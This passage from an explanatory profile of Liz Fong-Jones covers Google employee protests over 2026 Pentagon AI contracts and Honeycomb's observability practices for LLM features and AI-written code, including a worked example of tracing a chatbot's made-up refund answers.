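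Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and an anonymous DeepMind researcher said the total later reached around a thousand. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the signers included about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who gave their names. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that only this could guarantee that the company would not become associated with serious harm.

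Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. It also had a commercial argument it had lacked in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk." EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

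The letter fell far short of the 5 percent that Fong-Jones had called a credible threat. Google and its parent company already had more than 100,000 employees in 2019, so a thousand signatures probably came from less than 1 percent of the workforce. Some people would have signed if they had known about it. The DeepMind researcher said many staff had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly told them.

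Turner's campaign is a better test of whether objecting early works. Weeks before the deal, he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. At 11:45 one night, Turner learned through a group on the messaging app Signal that Google had signed. He left on 9 June. He had done almost everything Fong-Jones recommended in 2018 by starting early, working internally, finding the decision-makers and offering an alternative.

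Turner concluded that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that companies cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. Fong-Jones had also wanted formal power, but she wanted employees to hold some of it.

A Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts and said management had "lost its moral compass," according to Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, quit over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, quotes her letter urging colleagues to "stay human." Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff, but there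 is no sign that any of the resignations changed the Pentagon agreement.

Between 2023 and 2026, Fong-Jones appears to have made no public statement on military AI, AI risk, or AI's effect on workers' bargaining power. Her view of the agreement cannot be inferred from her earlier argument.

### Objections to the argument

The events of 2026 suggest that engineers may have lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers' influence. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Fong-Jones had relied on channels like these to spread the news in 2018.

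AI may weaken workers' leverage further. Laura Nolan said that companies want to move money into AI and think it "may even be able to replace engineers." The DeepMind researcher agreed that automation was reducing headcounts and making internal protest harder. Neither gave figures, and AI may not be able to do what companies expect. But their expectations are enough to affect bargaining, because a resignation doesn't threaten managers who already plan to cut the job, however much it would cost to hire a replacement.

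The effect is probably uneven. Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing a few leading researchers could matter a great deal. He put his hopes in Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, though this is a guess. Dean did leave in August, after Google had signed, and has not publicly connected his departure to the deal. If Turner is right, leverage has shifted to a few people Google badly wants to keep, which is a poor basis for a movement meant to protect contractors and people on work visas.

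Another objection is that elected governments should decide defence policy, and nobody elected Google's engineers. Pichai made a related point when he defended Nimbus as work for "like-minded governments that share democratic values." The objection is stronger against employees who want to decide what a country's military may do than against those who want to decide what they will help to build, since the government can find another supplier. Maven continued without Google, and the data-analysis company Palantir became its main software contractor.

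Leaving the limits to the law also assumes the law is adequate. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Employees can reasonably ask their company to set stricter limits until the law does, although the same reasoning would also justify staff blocking work that most voters support.

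Google has also argued that the activists do not represent their colleagues. In 2019 it told Kowitt that they were a small but vocal group. A leaked staff survey from that period partly supports both sides: 74 percent of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his management team, but that was down 18 percentage points from a year before. Under Fong-Jones's 5 percent rule, a minority can put pressure on a company, but the rule does not establish that the minority should speak for everyone else. A petition cannot settle that question either, because it does not count the people who disagree.

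DeepMind's London staff may soon hold a union ballot. On 12 November 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a vote. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. A union official said management had "refused to come to the table" in earlier talks. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

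The vote had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the union would represent 1,200 people. The organizers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Winning the ballot would not guarantee that right, because British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree separately to negotiate a right of refusal.

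## Large language models in software operations at Honeycomb

Fong-Jones joined Honeycomb in February 2019 as its first developer advocate, soon after resigning from Google. Charity Majors and Christine Yen had started the company in 2016 after leaving Facebook, because they were unhappy with the available tools for monitoring software (Honeycomb, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* reported that the job matched Fong-Jones's expertise, and that she also liked the company's commitment to corporate ethics and its having women in leadership roles. She was field CTO, advising customers on technical strategy, from October 2022 until she became a Technical Fellow in 2026.

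She also had a technical reason for the move. In Google SRE's *Creating Systems that are Safe with Liz Fong-Jones*, an interview from 2024 or earlier, she said many teams had set reliability targets but could not find out why they missed them. Honeycomb was good at investigating failures but had no product for setting targets, so she wanted to connect the two.

Fong-Jones, Majors and George Miranda published *Observability Engineering* in 2022. They rewrote most of it, with Honeycomb's Austin Parker, for *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda, 2026). The publisher says the new edition has four completely new chapters, including one on large language models (LLMs), while Honeycomb says it has 27. The new material covers how to check AI-written code and how to debug LLM features while customers are using them. Fong-Jones told Honeycomb (2026) that engineers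 cannot read every line when AI agents write most code changes, so "the proof has to come from production telemetry," meaning data from the running system.

This argument may be right, but Honeycomb has a commercial interest in it. Honeycomb sells software for collecting and searching this kind of data, and the more code companies ship without reading it, the more reason they have to buy that software. Three of the book's four authors work at Honeycomb, which gives the book away. In its press release, Honeycomb calls the book's thesis and the direction of its product "the same argument."

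### Following one request through a system

*AI Raises the Stakes for Observability Engineering*, a 2026 Techstrong TV interview, summarizes Fong-Jones's distinction between telemetry and observability. Telemetry is the raw data a system records. Observability is the ability to use that data and human knowledge to work out what the system is doing, including when it fails in ways nobody foresaw.

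Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot when a refund will arrive. The chatbot looks up the customer's account, searches the shop's help pages and sends the question and the search results to an LLM, which writes an answer. The system gives the request an ID and records each step under it, along with how long it took and details such as the software version. These records make up a trace. If the answer takes 4.5 seconds, an engineer can open the trace and see that the account lookup took 0.1 seconds, the LLM 1.3 and the search 3.1. An average response time for the whole site would show only that something was slow.

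The engineer then compares slow requests with normal ones and might find that nearly all the slow searches went to the same server. Honeycomb's BubbleUp feature automates this comparison. The engineer draws a box around the unusual requests on a chart, and the software lists the details that set them apart. Fong-Jones told Google SRE that the feature suggests where to look but cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

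LLM failures are harder to find. An LLM can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so an engineer may not be able to reproduce the failure. A wrong answer also raises no error. If the chatbot promises a refund within five days when the shop's policy is fourteen, the server still records "200 OK," the standard code for a successful request. According to Honeycomb's *Everything We Talked About at O11yCon 2026* (2026), Rick Clark of the technology company UST made this point about AI agents at the company's conference that May.

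### An illustrative example: 420 bad answers

Suppose the shop wants 97 percent of the chatbot's answers to be acceptable. That allows 300 failures in 10,000 requests, which works like the error budget for outages. This month reviewers check every answer and find 420 failures. If the true failure rate were 3 percent, the count would typically vary by about 17 in either direction, so chance might explain 310 failures, but the shop needs another explanation for 420.

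For each request, the team should have recorded:

- the full prompt, including which version of the shop's instructions it contained
- the model version
- each tool call, such as the help-page search, and what it returned
- the delay and the cost
- the user's reaction, such as rephrasing the question or asking for a human.

User reactions help to find failures but are not enough to count them, because a customer who believes a wrong answer will not complain.

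The team then groups the requests by each of these details and compares failure rates. The model version makes no difference. But the shop has been trying out new instructions on a fifth of its customers, and those requests fail 10.8 percent of the time, against about 2.6 percent for the rest. Splitting both groups by search result narrows it down further:

| Instructions | Help-page search | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
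|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Found a page | 7,200 | 180 | 2.5% |
| Old | Found nothing | 800 | 24 | 3.0% |
| New | Found a page | 1,800 | 46 | 2.6% |
| New | Found nothing | 200 | 170 | 85.0% |

The engineers read some of the 170 traces and find that the new instructions are missing a line telling the LLM to admit when it has no information, so it makes up a policy. To check that this is the cause, they restore the line and rerun each failed request several times, because the answers vary. If the fix works, they should expect about 255 failures in the next 10,000 requests, which is within the budget.

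An answer can also be correct but too slow or too expensive. In *30 to 70 PRs a day*, the slides for a London keynote, Fong-Jones (2026) recommends separate targets for delay and for cost per interaction. The software company Intercom, a Honeycomb customer, set a cost target for its customer-service agent, Fin. Fong-Jones says this caught wasteful requests that the finance department would otherwise have found a quarter later.

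### From skeptic to "AI realist"

In September 2025 Fong-Jones gave a talk in San Francisco that compared AI to chocolate, which is good in the right dish but does not belong on everything. According to Honeycomb's *Observability Day San Francisco*, she described herself as a former skeptic who had become a realist. After spending $713 on Anthropic's models to prototype a Honeycomb feature, she concluded that AI let a team get more done but did not necessarily make the work faster, and that it still needed expert attention. She said that "AI without observability is a liability" because it produces code nobody understands.

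Honeycomb's founders had just asked every employee to try to double their productivity within a year. In mid-2026 Fong-Jones reported the engineers' results in two posts, beginning with Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before merging it into the main codebase. Merged PRs on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 a day in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. By June, AI had contributed to at least 82.6 percent of new lines of code.

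Fong-Jones gave several caveats about the headline number. It is for peak days, usually Wednesdays, when engineers have no meetings. The average is about half as high. The company also reorganized and hired during the same period. Some of the increase was substitution: weekly changes with no sign of AI fell from about 120 to between 60 and 80, while changes with AI rose from almost none to between 150 and 200.

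The biggest jump came in February 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The number of people using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, barely changed between January and March, but sessions per person rose from 21 to 70. Fong-Jones attributes this to engineers delegating whole tasks instead of supervising every step.

She also writes that the gains were concentrated among the most productive engineers, which is only partly true. The increase in merges was far larger at the 75th percentile than at the 25th, but output rose by roughly 60 percent at both. It went from about 0.5 to 0.8 times the earlier median at the 25th percentile, and from about 1.8 to 2.9 times at the 75th.

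### Quality and human review

Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Fong-Jones argues that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, and that safeguards such as hourly releases and switches for turning off individual features have kept AI from causing a spectacular failure. Her figures fit the first claim poorly, because incidents rose by two-thirds between the two quarters while she says merges were roughly flat after adjusting for unusual weeks. The change in volume does not explain that rise, but faults may have taken months to surface, or part of the rise may be chance.

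She acknowledges that the incidents have put "real strain" on teams and that burnout is a risk. She would rather judge the effort by how much code needs rework over six months, but she has not yet published that figure.

The best evidence that AI-written code still needs expert review is a mistake Fong-Jones describes in Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*. She had submitted an optimization written with AI, and an automated reviewer warned of a severe timing bug in it. Her colleague Ian Wilkes knew the code and saw that the bug was impossible, because that part stored only directory names. He also thought the optimization was too complicated, so they shipped a simpler version with about 80 percent of the benefit and 10 percent of the complexity. She adds that an argument between two senior engineers is the easy case, and that junior engineers must also be able to block a senior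 colleague's work.

Her position has changed since the Google SRE interview, where she said AI should be a copilot and "not necessarily" the primary driver. She also warned that people who let a machine understand a system for them could end up like the pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX. Honeycomb now has an agent that writes code unsupervised after an engineer assigns it a task, and it accounted for 8.4 percent of merges in June. A person still has to approve every change. But review also used to teach engineers what their colleagues were building, and Honeycomb has had to create separate tools to keep them informed.

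Fong-Jones concedes to skeptics that a typical bank's engineering department won't get the same results unless it is willing to change how it works. She also concedes that AI makes small patches so easy that engineers may keep applying them when they should fix the underlying problem, and that the extra code still takes time to maintain. For open-source projects, whose volunteers have to review whatever strangers send them, she has suggested that contributors submit detailed bug reports instead of code, according to Packet Pushers' *The Future of Open-Source Contributions in the AI Age* (2026).

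Majors told Honeycomb that most teams are shipping faster without learning faster, and so are "just accumulating risk faster."

### Agents in incident investigations

Fong-Jones makes modest claims for agents that investigate incidents. She told Techstrong TV that they can write the code that records telemetry, search large amounts of data and help engineers ask questions, while people still make the judgments. At Honeycomb, AI has sometimes found a cause quickly, but it has also led engineers to pursue "a confident, wrong answer." She thinks it is too early to say whether AI makes incidents less severe.

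On 12 May 2026 Honeycomb (2026) announced Agent Timeline, which displays an agent's LLM calls, tool calls and handoffs to other agents in one view. It also announced an agent that starts investigating when an alert fires and proposes a fix "before an engineer even opens their laptop." Yen, the chief executive, said engineers were "drowning in uncertainty" because most observability tools were not built for AI agents.

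Honeycomb's *What Comes After Observability?*, by Parker, describes an agent that solved the company's standard demonstration problem for about 60 cents in 2025. Parker says agents now run about two million queries a month on Honeycomb and that people have not reduced their own querying. These figures are good evidence that agents are cheap and popular, but he does not report how often they find the right cause.

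Engineers from the payments company Stripe gave a more cautious account at the May conference. Their agent went wrong on a simple incident because a service's name did not match the one in its instructions. Logs were too long for the LLM to process, so the engineers had other agents summarize them first. They found it "very hard to make it work really well," and people still had to review the last 5 percent of the evaluations. Stripe has no obvious reason to undersell its own agent. Despite these problems, its engineers recommended connecting agents to tools like Honeycomb's as a quick way to help staff on call.

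### Evidence from outside Honeycomb

Fong-Jones cites a study of about 400 companies by DX, a firm that measures developer productivity, in which AI use rose 65 percent while merged changes rose only about 8 percent. She calls Honeycomb an outlier, which fits her view that AI amplifies a company's existing practices. But one successful company cannot establish that view. That would require comparing well-run and badly run companies that adopted the same tools.

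Fong-Jones's strongest corroboration comes from Intercom, which saw a similar jump in February 2026. Honeycomb calls this "the cleanest natural experiment" available to either company. But the two companies are not very independent of each other, since Honeycomb was following Intercom's approach, Intercom is its customer, and two of the book's guest contributors work on Intercom's Fin. Intercom reported reverting 0.53 percent of AI-written server code and 5.39 percent of human-written code, but Fong-Jones points out that people may be getting the harder changes.

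The research group Epoch AI studied public work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through mid-June 2026, using AI judges to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The results suggested a real gain, but Epoch considers its estimate an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

Other sources also support the claim that checking code is now the harder part. Speakers at the May conference said the volume of pull requests had risen by more than 90 percent and review time by 91 percent, and O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* identifies verification, review and security as the new constraints. However, the conference was Honeycomb's, and O'Reilly publishes Fong-Jones's book. Honeycomb's own merge figures also support the claim. In *Reflections on the 2x Initiative at Honeycomb*, the abstract for a talk scheduled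 for 16 December, Fong-Jones and Murphey (2026) write that merges "have held steady" since April. Yet in the first months of that period, Honeycomb's engineers moved to newer models and AI's share of new code kept rising.
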